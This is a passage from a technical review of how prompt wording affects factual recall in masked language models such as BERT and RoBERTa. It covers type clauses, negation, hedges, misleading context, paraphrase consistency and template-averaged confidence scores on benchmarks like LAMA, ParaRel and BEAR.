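| With range clause | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Entropy falls by 1.5 bits over all six words but doesn't change over the cities alone, because their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. If the published entropies cover the whole vocabulary, part of the fall with range clauses may reflect only a shift of probability toward words of the right type, which could also raise accuracy. Restricting the candidates to words of that type, as in Kassner and colleagues' typed querying, would remove this effect.

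A wording with higher average entropy can still produce more right answers. Either kind of appositive raises RoBERTa's accuracy on T-REx, but appositives also raise its entropy on known facts. Both results can hold because accuracy covers all the facts, and many of the gains may be on facts outside the known set. The experiment doesn't compare the entropy of right and wrong answers within each prompt form, so it doesn't show whether entropy is a better guide to correctness with clauses than with appositives.

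### Why appositives might do worse

Linzbach and colleagues suggest three explanations. One is dependency distance, which is how far apart two grammatically linked words are. In "the capital of ____", the blank comes two words after "capital". In "the capital of the country ____", it comes four words after, which may make the two harder for the model to connect. The clause "which is a country" follows the blank, so the distance stays at two. Domain types don't change the distance in either syntax because they are near the subject.

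This explanation fits the accuracy results well. Appositives lower accuracy by about ten points when they separate the relation from the blank and by about two when they don't.

Such links might matter if, as Dietze, Jabeen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Towards syntax-aware pretraining and prompt engineering for knowledge retrieval*, a relation corresponds to certain grammatical paths between names. "Orwell wrote 1984" and "1984 was written by Orwell" differ in word order, but in both a form of "write" links the author to the book. If models learn facts through such paths, an extra noun on the path could interfere with recall. This was a hypothesis in a position paper, which proposed controlled tests like CONPARE-LAMA to examine the role of syntax.

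CONPARE-LAMA can't separate the effect of syntax from that of distance or word order, because range information always comes after the blank in a clause and before it in an appositive. A prompt such as "Paris is the capital of ____, a country" would help, because it has an appositive but keeps the relation next to the blank. If it did as well as "which is a country", distance or word order would be a better explanation than syntax.

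The most accurate of the prompts with one type puts the range clause, "which is a country", after the answer. Causal models predict the answer before they reach that clause, so it can't help them unless the prompt gives the type information first.

The second explanation is that appositives are rarer than clauses in the training text. This is plausible, though Linzbach and colleagues give no counts. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) that prompts with lower perplexity, whose wording is more familiar to the model, perform better on a wide range of tasks. Linzbach and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for judging prompts by entropy. But perplexity measures how predictable the prompt's own words are, and the answer to a highly predictable prompt can still be uncertain.

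If rarity were the main cause, domain appositives should also do much worse than domain clauses, unless "the city Paris" is far more common than "the capital of the country France". *The language of prompting* (2023) offers a way to check this. It uses sets of prompts that differ in one grammatical feature at a time and correlates accuracy with perplexity, length and word frequency. The same analysis of the seven CONPARE-LAMA forms would show whether familiarity accounts for the gap.

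The third explanation, based on meaning, fits the results least well. In some theories, an appositive conveys background information without asserting it, so a model might give it less weight. But linguists commonly say the same of clauses like "which is a country" when a comma sets them off, and those clauses gave the highest accuracy overall.

### The pilot study and later work

A year earlier, the same group had found that extra clauses made accuracy much worse. Linzbach, Tressel and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Prompt Syntax*, wrote three additional templates for each of the 41 T-REx relations. A compound sentence has two or more independent clauses, a complex one has a main clause and at least one dependent clause, and a compound-complex one has both features. These are the shares of facts that two versions of BERT got right:

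| Model | Plain | Compound | Complex | Compound-complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 28.2% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| BERT-large | 30.2% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 18.0% |

The plain prompt also gave the best results with the four other BERT variants tested. Three of these ignore capital letters and scored only 3.1% to 3.5% even with the plain prompt, possibly because the answer key contains capitalized names. For one-to-one relations, the other prompts did only slightly worse. With BERT-large, the right answer was in the top ten for 85% of those facts with plain prompts and for 81% to 85% with the others.

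Template wording may explain much of the difference between the two studies. For capitals, the plain template was "The capital of X is ____", while the complex one was "X is the country, who's capital is ____", which misspells "whose". One compound template, "X maintains diplomatic relations with countries and ____ is one of them", puts the relation and the blank in separate clauses, whereas CONPARE-LAMA always keeps them in the same main clause.

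The other major difference is how the types were chosen. In the pilot, a person wrote one version of each template, and every fact in the relation used it. In CONPARE-LAMA, the software used the answer key to choose the most helpful type for each fact. Extra clauses halved accuracy in the pilot and raised it in CONPARE-LAMA, so at least some of the later gain might come from the selection. Someone could test this with the existing CONPARE-LAMA prompts by choosing one type per relation on a separate set of facts and then rerunning the seven prompts.

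Rerunning the test on larger models would also be useful. Linzbach and colleagues used only base models because earlier work had found that larger ones were only marginally more consistent across paraphrases. But similar consistency doesn't show that type information would have the same effect on accuracy or entropy in a larger model.

Later research on prompt syntax has mostly used generative models. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) compares how different kinds of rewording affect performance on many tasks. On information extraction, syntactic changes lowered average performance across models by 11.4%, but lowered Mixtral 8x7B's by only 4.7%. Vocabulary changes hurt most models, lowering average performance by 13.6%, but raised Mixtral's by 8.2%.

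*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) isolates syntax differently, by rewriting benchmark questions without adding information, for example by changing active sentences to passive. This avoids having to choose a type, but it can't show which sentence structure makes added information easiest for a model to use.

Newer models can still be very sensitive to phrasing. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a statement that contradicted a memorized fact and then asked about the fact in five ways. Changing the phrasing shifted the results by 7 to 16 percentage points in GPT-2 models. In one newer model with 14 billion parameters, 0% of answers followed the memorized fact with a standard question format, compared with 95% with a phrasing built around "of course".

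## Negation, hedges and surrounding context

Adding type information to a prompt does not change the right answer, but adding "not" should, because "Birds cannot fly" contradicts "Birds can fly". A hedge such as "possibly" does not change the fact but might reasonably lower the model's confidence, and nearby text should matter only if it is relevant. Experiments with such changes show whether BERT's probabilities depend on a sentence's meaning or mainly on its words.

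### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a negation by hand into LAMA's templates and compared the top answers with and without it. BERT-large gave the same top answer to both versions for 45% of many-to-one facts in T-REx, 54% of many-to-many facts and 23% of one-to-one facts. The one-to-one figure is lower partly because the model changed its answers sensibly. After "The capital of X is not", its top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which all fit naturally.

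Repeating an answer isn't always a mistake. If a model wrongly places someone's birth in Rome, "was not born in Rome" is true. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, avoid this problem by counting only how often the original right answer still comes first. These are their results on T-REx, before and after a short period of extra training:

| Model | Plain prompt | Negated prompt | Plain, after training | Negated, after training |
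|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.5% | 22.3% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| BERT-large | 30.0% | 24.9% | 29.0% | 5.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.9% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% |

In the "negated" columns, lower is better. RoBERTa-base produces the original answer almost as often with "not" as without it. It seems to handle negation twice as well as BERT-base only because it gets fewer facts right to begin with.

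In the extra training, the model judged whether the second of two Wikipedia sentences followed from the first. A program made the false examples by adding or removing a negation. Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could also reach a low error rate by answering negated prompts at random. But accuracy on plain prompts hardly changed, so the models learned to treat negated prompts differently.

Negated prompts are also a poor test of accuracy because so many words correctly fill the blank. For this reason, *What BERT is not* (2019) does not measure accuracy on prompts like "A robin is not a ____". The probability of the original answer is more informative, since it should fall when "not" is added. Kassner and Schütze print eight examples for BERT-large, in which this probability falls five times, rises twice and stays the same once. If the published scores are natural logarithms, the probability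 of "dog" falls only from 0.90 to 0.82 when "A beagle is a type of ____" is negated. The probability of "Plato" rises from 0.22 in "Platonism is named after ____" to 0.79 in "Platonism is not named after ____", so a confidence threshold between those values would reject the true statement and accept the false one.

More recent causal models respond to negation more consistently. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the logits of a right and a wrong answer and finds that adding "not" reliably shifts the difference between them in the correct direction. Most of the models were almost perfect on positive prompts but significantly worse on negative ones, so the shift was often too small to change which answer had the higher logit.

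### Negation that rules out one word

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, designed a test that doesn't depend on stored facts. It uses pairs of sentences such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____." For each model, they kept only combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model repeated the verb. They then negated one or both sentences. One negation makes the repeated verb contradictory, while two make it natural again. As a control, they inserted "very", which shouldn't matter. The table shows how often the verb lost first place:

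| Change | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to" | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy to" | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Both negations | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very happy to" | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

BERT-base changed its answer far more often after "very" than after "not". BERT-large's 44.7% for "not" is close to its 42.9% for "very", so it is weak evidence of a response to negation. Only RoBERTa-large responded clearly to a negation in either sentence, and it still repeated the contradictory verb in 17% to 35% of cases. For RoBERTa-base, the paper's text gives somewhat lower figures than its table, but the pattern is the same.

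*Life after BERT* (2022) called RoBERTa-large sensitive to negation because it changed its answer in 33% of cases on a test of only 18 sentence pairs. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) expanded that test to two sets of about 750 pairs. Adding "not" changed BERT-base's top answer in 17% of the original pairs but in 54% and 36% of the new ones. RoBERTa-large changed its answer in 65% and 70% of the new pairs. The early tests therefore made BERT's answers look more stable than they are. But this measure counts any change, and adding "very" can change a quarter of BERT-base's answers, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily show sensitivity to negation. None of these tests included ModernBERT.

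### "Possibly", "certainly" and "I'm 75% confident"

Kissling and colleagues inserted hedges into the BEAR templates, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan", and used the top probability as the confidence score. Because the models were overconfident without hedges, they expected weaker wording to reduce the calibration error. An earlier version of the paper, which covers six masked models but not ModernBERT, gives these changes in adaptive calibration error (ACE). Positive numbers mean worse calibration:

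| Hedge | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | XLM-RoBERTa-base | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | 0.003 | 0.028 | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| "certainly" | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| "0% confident" | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.028 | −0.018 | 0.023 | −0.011 |
| "25% confident" | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.023 | −0.002 |
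| "50% confident" | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.023 | −0.026 |
| "75% confident" | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.014 | −0.006 | 0.017 | −0.020 |
| "100% confident" | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.009 | −0.006 | 0.025 | −0.033 |

These changes are small relative to the models' initial errors, which were 0.44 or more. "Possibly" worsened calibration in five of the six models, but by 0.003 or less in three of those five.

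Accuracy mostly fell as well. BERT-base lost 1.1 percentage points with "possibly" and 0.9 with "certainly". RoBERTa-base gained 0.2 points with "certainly", the only improvement in any model.

The two measures together show roughly what happened to confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ACE is average confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\Delta\text{confidence} = \Delta\text{ACE} + \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

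BERT-base's confidence fell by 0.008 with "possibly" and by 0.002 with "certainly". Its calibration got worse only because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did. RoBERTa-base's confidence rose by about 0.018 with "certainly" and fell slightly with "possibly". Both of RoBERTa-base's changes were in the expected direction.

A lower calibration error doesn't show that a model understood the hedge. XLM-RoBERTa-large improved most with "I'm 100% confident that", which reduced its error by 0.033. Its accuracy didn't rise, so its average confidence must have fallen by at least that much. The phrase declares complete certainty but made the model less confident, which reduced the error because the model had been overconfident. Any added phrase that brings the options' scores closer together would have the same effect, whatever it means. Testing a neutral phrase of the same length, like the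 "very" in the negation test, would show how much of the change comes from simply adding words.

It is unclear whether a model should respond to a hedge. Writers use "possibly" for claims they are unsure of, so a good predictor of text might spread its probability more widely after that word. But the hedge doesn't change where Balach Marri died, so a score meant to show whether the model has the fact right shouldn't depend on it.

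Some larger causal models did respond as expected. For gemma-7b, "possibly" reduced the error by 0.006 and "certainly" raised it by 0.023. Numerical hedges disrupted its answers much more, and "I'm 25% confident that" cut its accuracy by 15 points.

### Misleading words before the blank

Kassner and Schütze also tested the effect of words that people would ignore. They took facts that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front as a question, which they call a misprime. For "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____", BERT-large assigns Moscow a probability of 0.30. Adding "Kiev?" in front lowers Moscow to 0.002 and raises Kiev to nearly 1. The model's answer is now wrong, but its confidence has more than tripled, so a confidence threshold would accept the error.

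The damage depended on the inserted word. These are the percentage points of accuracy lost on T-REx, starting from 100%:

| Inserted word | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 12.7 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| Right answer for another subject | 20.6 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| Wrong answer the model already ranked highly | 30.1 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

The test began with only correct answers, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Plausible wrong answers lowered it far more than random objects, which serve as a baseline for this effect. Still, a text that opens with "Kiev?" may well go on to mention Kiev, so repeating the word is a reasonable prediction of text even though it is a bad answer.

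In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) used more natural distractions. Their basic prompt is "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ____." Every BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 model they tested preferred Paris to the other capitals on their list. They then added irrelevant details, such as that Sebastian has visited Indonesia. A single distractor of a related type clearly reduced accuracy and sharply cut the probability of the right answer. A second and third had little further effect, and some models recovered. Unrelated details, such as that he drives a car, lowered the probability gradually. RoBERTa-large was least affected, which Pandia and Ettinger think may be due to its larger training set.

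### Adding a passage

Text around a prompt can also supply the answer. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, added passages of up to a few sentences to LAMA prompts without training the model further. BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx was:

| Added passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Wikipedia text matched to the fact | 62.6% |
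| First paragraph found by a search system | 43.1% |
| Text generated by a causal model | 31.1% |
| Text about another subject with a different answer | 31.8% |

Most of the gain from searching came from paragraphs that contained the answer, which corrected 14.0% of all answers and turned 2.4% from right to wrong. Paragraphs without the answer corrected 3.2% and turned 3.9% from right to wrong.

Adding a retrieved passage sometimes changed the probabilities a lot. For "Allan Sandage works in the field of ____", BERT-large's top word was "engineering", at 0.045. A passage about variable stars in other galaxies raised the probability of "astronomy", his real field, to nearly 1. The effect was sometimes weaker even when the passage clearly stated the answer. When the passage called Giacomo Tedesco a football midfielder, BERT-large gave "midfielder" a probability of only 0.50 as his position.

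Passages about other subjects, meant to mislead the model, reduced accuracy by only half a point, although they corrected 3.3% of answers and made another 3.7% wrong. This robustness depended on putting a separator token between the prompt and the passage and labeling them as different segments. When the two were joined as one segment, misleading passages lowered BERT-large's accuracy by 12.4 points on average across LAMA.

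Petroni and colleagues trace this to a second task in BERT's original training, which was to judge whether one segment of text follows another. On T-REx, BERT judged that 90% of the retrieved passages belonged with the prompt, but only 14% of the misleading ones. The higher BERT scored a passage on this task, the more the passage changed the right answer's probability. They plot the absolute change, so the relationship doesn't show whether a passage helped. A high score also doesn't show that a passage is true, since BERT accepted 97% of the generated passages even though they lowered accuracy slightly overall.

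RoBERTa, which was not trained on next-sentence prediction, was more vulnerable than BERT to misleading passages, and separating the passage from the prompt helped it less. This fits the explanation that next-sentence prediction protected BERT, but RoBERTa also lacks BERT's segment labels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training task from that of the labels.

### Where word association falls short

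Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT mostly fills a blank with words that often occur with the subject, whether or not the sentence contains "not". This agrees with evidence from Elazar and colleagues that co-occurrence drives factual predictions. It would also explain why adding "Kiev?" or mentioning a visit to Indonesia leads to wrong predictions, and why a passage about stars improves predictions about an astronomer. However, association between nearby words can't be the full explanation.

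A misprime doesn't need to be very near the prompt to cause errors. When Kassner and Schütze placed 20 neutral sentences between the two, the loss on many-to-one facts fell from 59.9 to 41.2 points, but the loss on places of birth hardly fell, from 99.5 to 98.4. Word order also matters. When Pandia and Ettinger asked about a person mentioned after the distractor, the sharp drop caused by one distractor disappeared in every model except the smallest GPT-2. They suggest that models may link a name mainly with the words that follow it. The effect of separating a prompt from a misleading passage must come from how BERT treats boundaries, since the words are the same.

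A variant of Kletz and colleagues' test makes RoBERTa-large's response to negation even harder to explain by association. The variant replaces "she" or "he" in the second sentence with a name. When both sentences named the same person, negating the first stopped the model from predicting the repeated verb in 64.1% of cases. When the second named a different person of the same gender, this happened in only 1.9% of cases. The model's answers were largely consistent with the fact that one person's dislike of drinking doesn't imply another's.

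In one experiment, training BERT's network to fill in blanks did not teach it to apply negation to new sentences, but further training to label sentences as true or false did. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model filled in the blank correctly in about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of new ones. After the further training, it classified every new sentence correctly.

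## Combining answers from several wordings

Paraphrasing a prompt, unlike adding "not" to it, should leave a model's answer unchanged. When paraphrases do change the answer, at least some of the answers came from the wording and not from a stored fact. Researchers have tried pooling answers from several wordings to get more of them right, and treating agreement between wordings as a sign that an answer can be trusted.

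### How often paraphrases give the same answer

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrased templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with 2 to 20 for each. They started from LAMA's templates, added correct paraphrases from an earlier collection and from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote others themselves. Graduate students who checked a sample accepted 95.5% of the pairs as paraphrases.

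Paraphrase consistency is the share of template pairs that lead to the same top answer. A fact with $n$ templates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If five templates give Basel three times and Vienna and Zurich once each, 3 of the 10 pairs match, so consistency is 30%. ParaRel's scores cover 31 relations in which each subject has a single right answer, and the candidates are the objects that occur with the relation:

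| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right under every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

Consistency varied widely around these averages, depending on the relation. BERT-large's consistency was 92% for capitals and 44% for who owns a company or product. When asked in three ways who developed iCloud, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony. Even when two templates differed only in tense or word order, the BERT models gave different answers about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

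On MyriadLAMA, where Zhao and colleagues used far more varied wordings, BERT-base gave the same answer to both prompts in only 16.8% of pairs, BERT-large in 17.1% and the version with whole-word masking in 15.2%. The dataset's 4,100 templates derive from five handwritten ones per relation, which GPT-4 paraphrased before people removed the poor paraphrases. The five handwritten templates differ in more than vocabulary. One is always a question followed by its answer, and others only imply the relation, such as "X spent the last years of life in Y" for a place of death.

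The drop from about 60% to 17% doesn't mean the models are that much less consistent than ParaRel suggested. MyriadLAMA's figures use the whole vocabulary, so "UK" and "Britain" count as different answers, as do a city and a year after "died in". Some of its templates also change the question a little. In a blind check of 200 templates, the paper's first author judged that 83% hold whenever the relation does, and that nearly all the others hold for at least some facts.

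Most of the variation comes from the template. BERT-base gave the same answer to 57% of pairs when Zhao and colleagues changed only the subject's name, for example to an alias from Wikidata, but to 15% when they changed only the template.

They also measured how much accuracy varies with the choice of prompts by drawing 50,000 sets of prompts and scoring each set. BERT-base averaged 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points and a gap of 15.3 points between the best and worst sets. The paper describes choosing a prompt separately for each of the 24,643 subject-relation pairs, but independent choices would give a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. The larger standard deviation suggests that each set used one template for all the facts in a relation, as most studies of factual blanks do. A study that uses one template per relation could therefore report quite different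 accuracy for the same model if it chose other, equally reasonable templates.

Larger causal models answer more consistently when the prompt includes solved examples. With four examples in the same template, Llama 3 8B gave matching answers to 40% of pairs, and the range across draws shrank to 2.2 points. However, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, find that tiny changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning still considerably alter which gaps in a large model's knowledge the usual tests detect.

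### Pooling wordings for accuracy

The first attempts to combine wordings aimed only at more right answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected up to 40 prompts per relation from each of two sources. They took phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and they paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They ranked the prompts by accuracy on separate training facts and averaged the log probabilities from the best $K$:

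$$s(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln P(y\mid x,t_i)$$

A softmax over $s$ gives the combined distribution. Averaging logarithms penalizes an answer that any one prompt makes very improbable, while averaging plain probabilities lets a single confident prompt dominate. The paper's example of who developed DirectX shows the difference. BERT's log probabilities under three prompts were:

| Prompt | Microsoft (right) | Intel |
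|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by ____" | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| "____ released the DirectX" | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| "DirectX is created by ____" | −2.23 | −2.30 |

Microsoft's average log probability is −2.07 and Intel's is below −2.18, so the combined answer is Microsoft, which is correct. Averaging plain probabilities instead ranks Intel higher, with at least 0.15 to Microsoft's 0.13, because Intel's probability is 0.35 on the first prompt alone.

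Jiang and colleagues also learned a weight for each prompt from the training facts. The best single prompts from any of their collections raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 34.1%, and learned weights raised it to 39.6%. For BERT-large, the figures were 32.3%, 39.4% and 43.9%. With equal weights, accuracy was usually highest with two or three mined prompts. The learned weights tended to concentrate on one prompt, such as "X who converted to Y", which got a weight of 0.615 for the religion relation.

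Some of this gain probably comes from favoring common answers, as with the tuned prompts described earlier, because the weights were fitted to training facts with a similar mix of answers. When every distinct answer counts equally, however often it occurs, BERT-base improves from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5. Jiang and colleagues judged the combined distributions by accuracy, so their results don't show whether pooling also improves confidence.

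### Training a model to be consistent

Another approach changes the model so that different wordings give the same answer in the first place. Elazar and colleagues continued BERT-base's training with an extra loss for each fact,

$$\sum_{n<m}\Bigl[D(Q_n\,\|\,Q_m)+D(Q_m\,\|\,Q_n)\Bigr]$$

where $Q_n$ is the distribution over the relation's candidates under template $n$, and $D$ is the KL divergence. The sum is zero only when all the templates give identical distributions. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Nearly half of the gain in consistency came from filling in blanks in the templates, which raised it to 60.9% without the new loss.

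With the new loss alone, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%. The loss doesn't take the correct answer into account, and the easiest way for a model to give the same answer under every template is to rely less on the input.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, got a larger improvement without training directly for consistency. They used Wikidata to find Wikipedia passages in which the subject and relation allow only one object, and trained the model to fill in that object. For example, a passage saying that Steven Spielberg directed "War Horse" qualifies if the blank replaces Spielberg, but not if it replaces the film, because he directed many films. With two more training tasks about these clues to the object, RoBERTa-base's consistency on ParaRel rose from 52.1% to 67.1% and its accuracy from 39.5% to 49.4%.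 Accuracy also rose from 33.1% to 40.4% on facts missing from the extra training data, and from 10.5% to 19.4% on the balanced facts of WIKI-UNI.

### Three scores from five templates

Neither approach gives a score for how far to trust an answer. Kissling and colleagues tested three such scores on BEAR. BEAR came with three templates per relation, and they used ChatGPT to bring the number to five. Each template $i$ gives an answer $a_i$ and a confidence $c_i$, the top probability after the softmax over the options. They used the answer with the lowest confidence as the single answer $\hat a$ for all five templates.

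Averaged confidence adds up the confidences of the templates that gave the chosen answer and divides by five. The agreement share counts those templates instead. The entropy score is one minus the entropy of the answers, where $q_a$ is the share of templates that gave answer $a$:

$$C_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a}c_i \qquad C_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a}1 \qquad C_{\text{entropy}}=1+\sum_a q_a\log q_a$$

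Suppose the five templates give these answers for the birthplace of Anna Keller, the invented chemist from Basel:

| Template | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basel | 0.9 |
| 2 | Basel | 0.8 |
| 3 | Vienna | 0.6 |
| 4 | Basel | 0.7 |
| 5 | Zurich | 0.5 |

Zurich is chosen because it has the lowest confidence, 0.5, although three templates gave Basel. Zurich's averaged confidence is 0.5/5, or 0.10, and its agreement share is 0.2. A majority vote would choose Basel, which has an averaged confidence of 0.48 and an agreement share of 0.6.

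The entropy is the same whichever answer is chosen. With shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.37 bits and the score is −0.37. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.95 and the score is 0.05. Five different answers would give a score of −1.32 in bits or −0.61 with natural logarithms. Because the score can be negative in either unit, it can't be read as the probability that the answer is correct. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\log 5$, would keep the score between 0 and 1 and give 0.41 in the example.

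### Results on BEAR

Averaging confidence across templates reduces calibration error. BERT-base's adaptive error falls from 0.454 with one template to 0.218, and ModernBERT-large's falls from 0.400 to 0.116. The margin, which needs only one template, gives errors of 0.295 and 0.254 for the same two models.

In the paper's tables, the entropy score has an even lower adaptive error for masked models, but averaged confidence has a better Brier score, which also depends on ranking. The entropy score doesn't depend on the models' probabilities or on which answer is chosen, so it would give Zurich and Basel the same confidence in the example.

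The agreement share does much worse than averaging, with a Brier score of 0.338 against 0.205 for BERT-base. Kissling and colleagues conclude that log-likelihoods capture confidence much better than agreement does. But the scores' different scales also affect the comparison. At least one template always gives the chosen answer, so the agreement share can't be lower than 0.2, while BERT-base is right only 18.1% of the time with a typical template. The share will therefore be overconfident for BERT-base unless combining the templates makes its answers more accurate. Rescaling both scores using answers marked right or wrong would make the comparison fairer.

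The Brier score also depends on the rule for choosing the answer. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers six of the eight masked models, choosing BERT-base's most confident answer gave a score of 0.247, and a plurality vote gave 0.244. Requiring all five answers to match lowered the score to 0.114, but Kissling and colleagues counted every failed vote as an error of zero. A rule that rejected every fact would therefore get a perfect score, so the voting figures can't be compared with the others.

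### Information or lower confidence

Averaging lowers confidence scores because the sum includes only the templates that gave the chosen answer but is always divided by five. An answer that only one template gives can't score above 0.2, and even a unanimous answer scores no more than the mean of its five confidences. Choosing the least confident answer lowers the scores further. These reductions would make an overconfident model less overconfident even if agreement between templates were unrelated to correctness.

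The Brier scores allow a rough estimate of how much is mere shrinkage. If a model is overconfident by the same amount $d$ everywhere, miscalibration adds $d^2$ to its Brier score. Lowering the error from $d_1$ to $d_2$ should then lower the Brier score by $d_1^2-d_2^2$, with no improvement in ranking. For BERT-base that is $0.454^2-0.218^2$, or 0.159, and the actual fall is 0.162:

| Model | Adaptive error | Brier score | Actual fall in Brier | Fall from shrinkage alone | Constant guess |
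|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.454 → 0.218 | 0.367 → 0.205 | 0.162 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
| BERT-large | 0.452 → 0.198 | 0.373 → 0.196 | 0.177 | 0.165 | 0.156 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.482 → 0.165 | 0.387 → 0.162 | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.441 → 0.144 | 0.367 → 0.158 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.585 → 0.274 | 0.481 → 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.267 | 0.099 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.559 → 0.249 | 0.461 → 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.250 | 0.117 |

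Shrinkage could explain nearly all of the improvement in the BERT models and all of it in the multilingual ones. The two RoBERTa models improve by 0.020 and 0.035 more than expected from shrinkage, possibly because agreement between templates adds information. This estimate of shrinkage's effect is crude, because real overconfidence varies from bin to bin. For gemma-7b, a causal model that was already fairly well calibrated, the Brier score fell by 0.050, compared with only 0.004 expected from shrinkage, so combining templates probably adds information for that model.

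The last column gives the Brier score each model would get by always stating its accuracy as its confidence. BERT-base still scores worse than this constant guess, at 0.205 against 0.148. ModernBERT-large appears to score better than its constant guess (0.172), and RoBERTa-large scores slightly better than its own (0.166). No masked model did so with one template, and doing so requires more than better calibration.

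The paper doesn't tabulate the accuracy of the combined answers, so the constant guesses in these comparisons use average accuracy over single templates. If choosing the least confident answer often replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the combined accuracy is lower than that average and the constant guess is harder to beat. RoBERTa-large's advantage would disappear if its accuracy were below 19.7% instead of 21.1%.

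The Brier score can even be better for such choices. In the example, answering "Zurich" with a confidence of 0.10 is wrong but adds a penalty of only $0.10^2$, or 0.01, while the correct answer, "Basel", with a confidence of 0.48 adds $0.52^2$, or 0.27. The wrong answer therefore gets the better score, although the correct one is more useful to someone who wants to know the birthplace. Publishing the combined accuracy beside each Brier score would show how often this happens. To isolate the information in agreement, one could also hold the answers fixed and compare how well the single-template and combined scores rank them.

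### When agreement misleads

Agreement between templates is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if wrong answers tend to differ from one template to the next. Suppose each template is right 40% of the time, its errors are spread evenly over five wrong answers, and the templates err independently. Five matching answers would then be right 99% of the time. Suppose instead that for 30% of facts every template gives the same wrong answer, and that errors on the other facts are independent. Each template can still be right 40% of the time overall, but five matching answers would be right 12% of the time.

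Real models lie somewhere between these cases. In ParaRel, BERT-base gave matching answers to 63.8% of template pairs for facts that at least one template got right, and to 46.5% for facts that none did. So agreement is more common where the model can produce the right answer. But 37% of the facts belong to the second group, and every match on those is a match on a wrong answer. They make up about 30% of all the matching pairs, so at least that share of agreements is wrong. (The calculation treats averages over relations as if they were averages over facts, so it is approximate.)

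BERT-large made such an error with Yahoo! Messenger, answering "Microsoft" for three templates about its developer even though the correct answer, Yahoo, is part of the subject's name. Averaging over templates can't remove a preference that they all share, such as BERT-base's preference for "Christian". Running every template without a subject would help detect such a preference. If the templates produce the same answer without a subject, their agreement on that answer when the subject is included is only weak evidence that it is correct.

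Agreement across wordings doesn't require much knowledge either. Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa-style models trained on different amounts of text. The one trained on a million words was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on ten million (29.8%) and a hundred million (31.5%), but it was the least accurate of the three. It also had fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not be the cause. Training a model for consistency can also make its answers match on facts it doesn't know, which would make agreement a worse guide to which answers are right.

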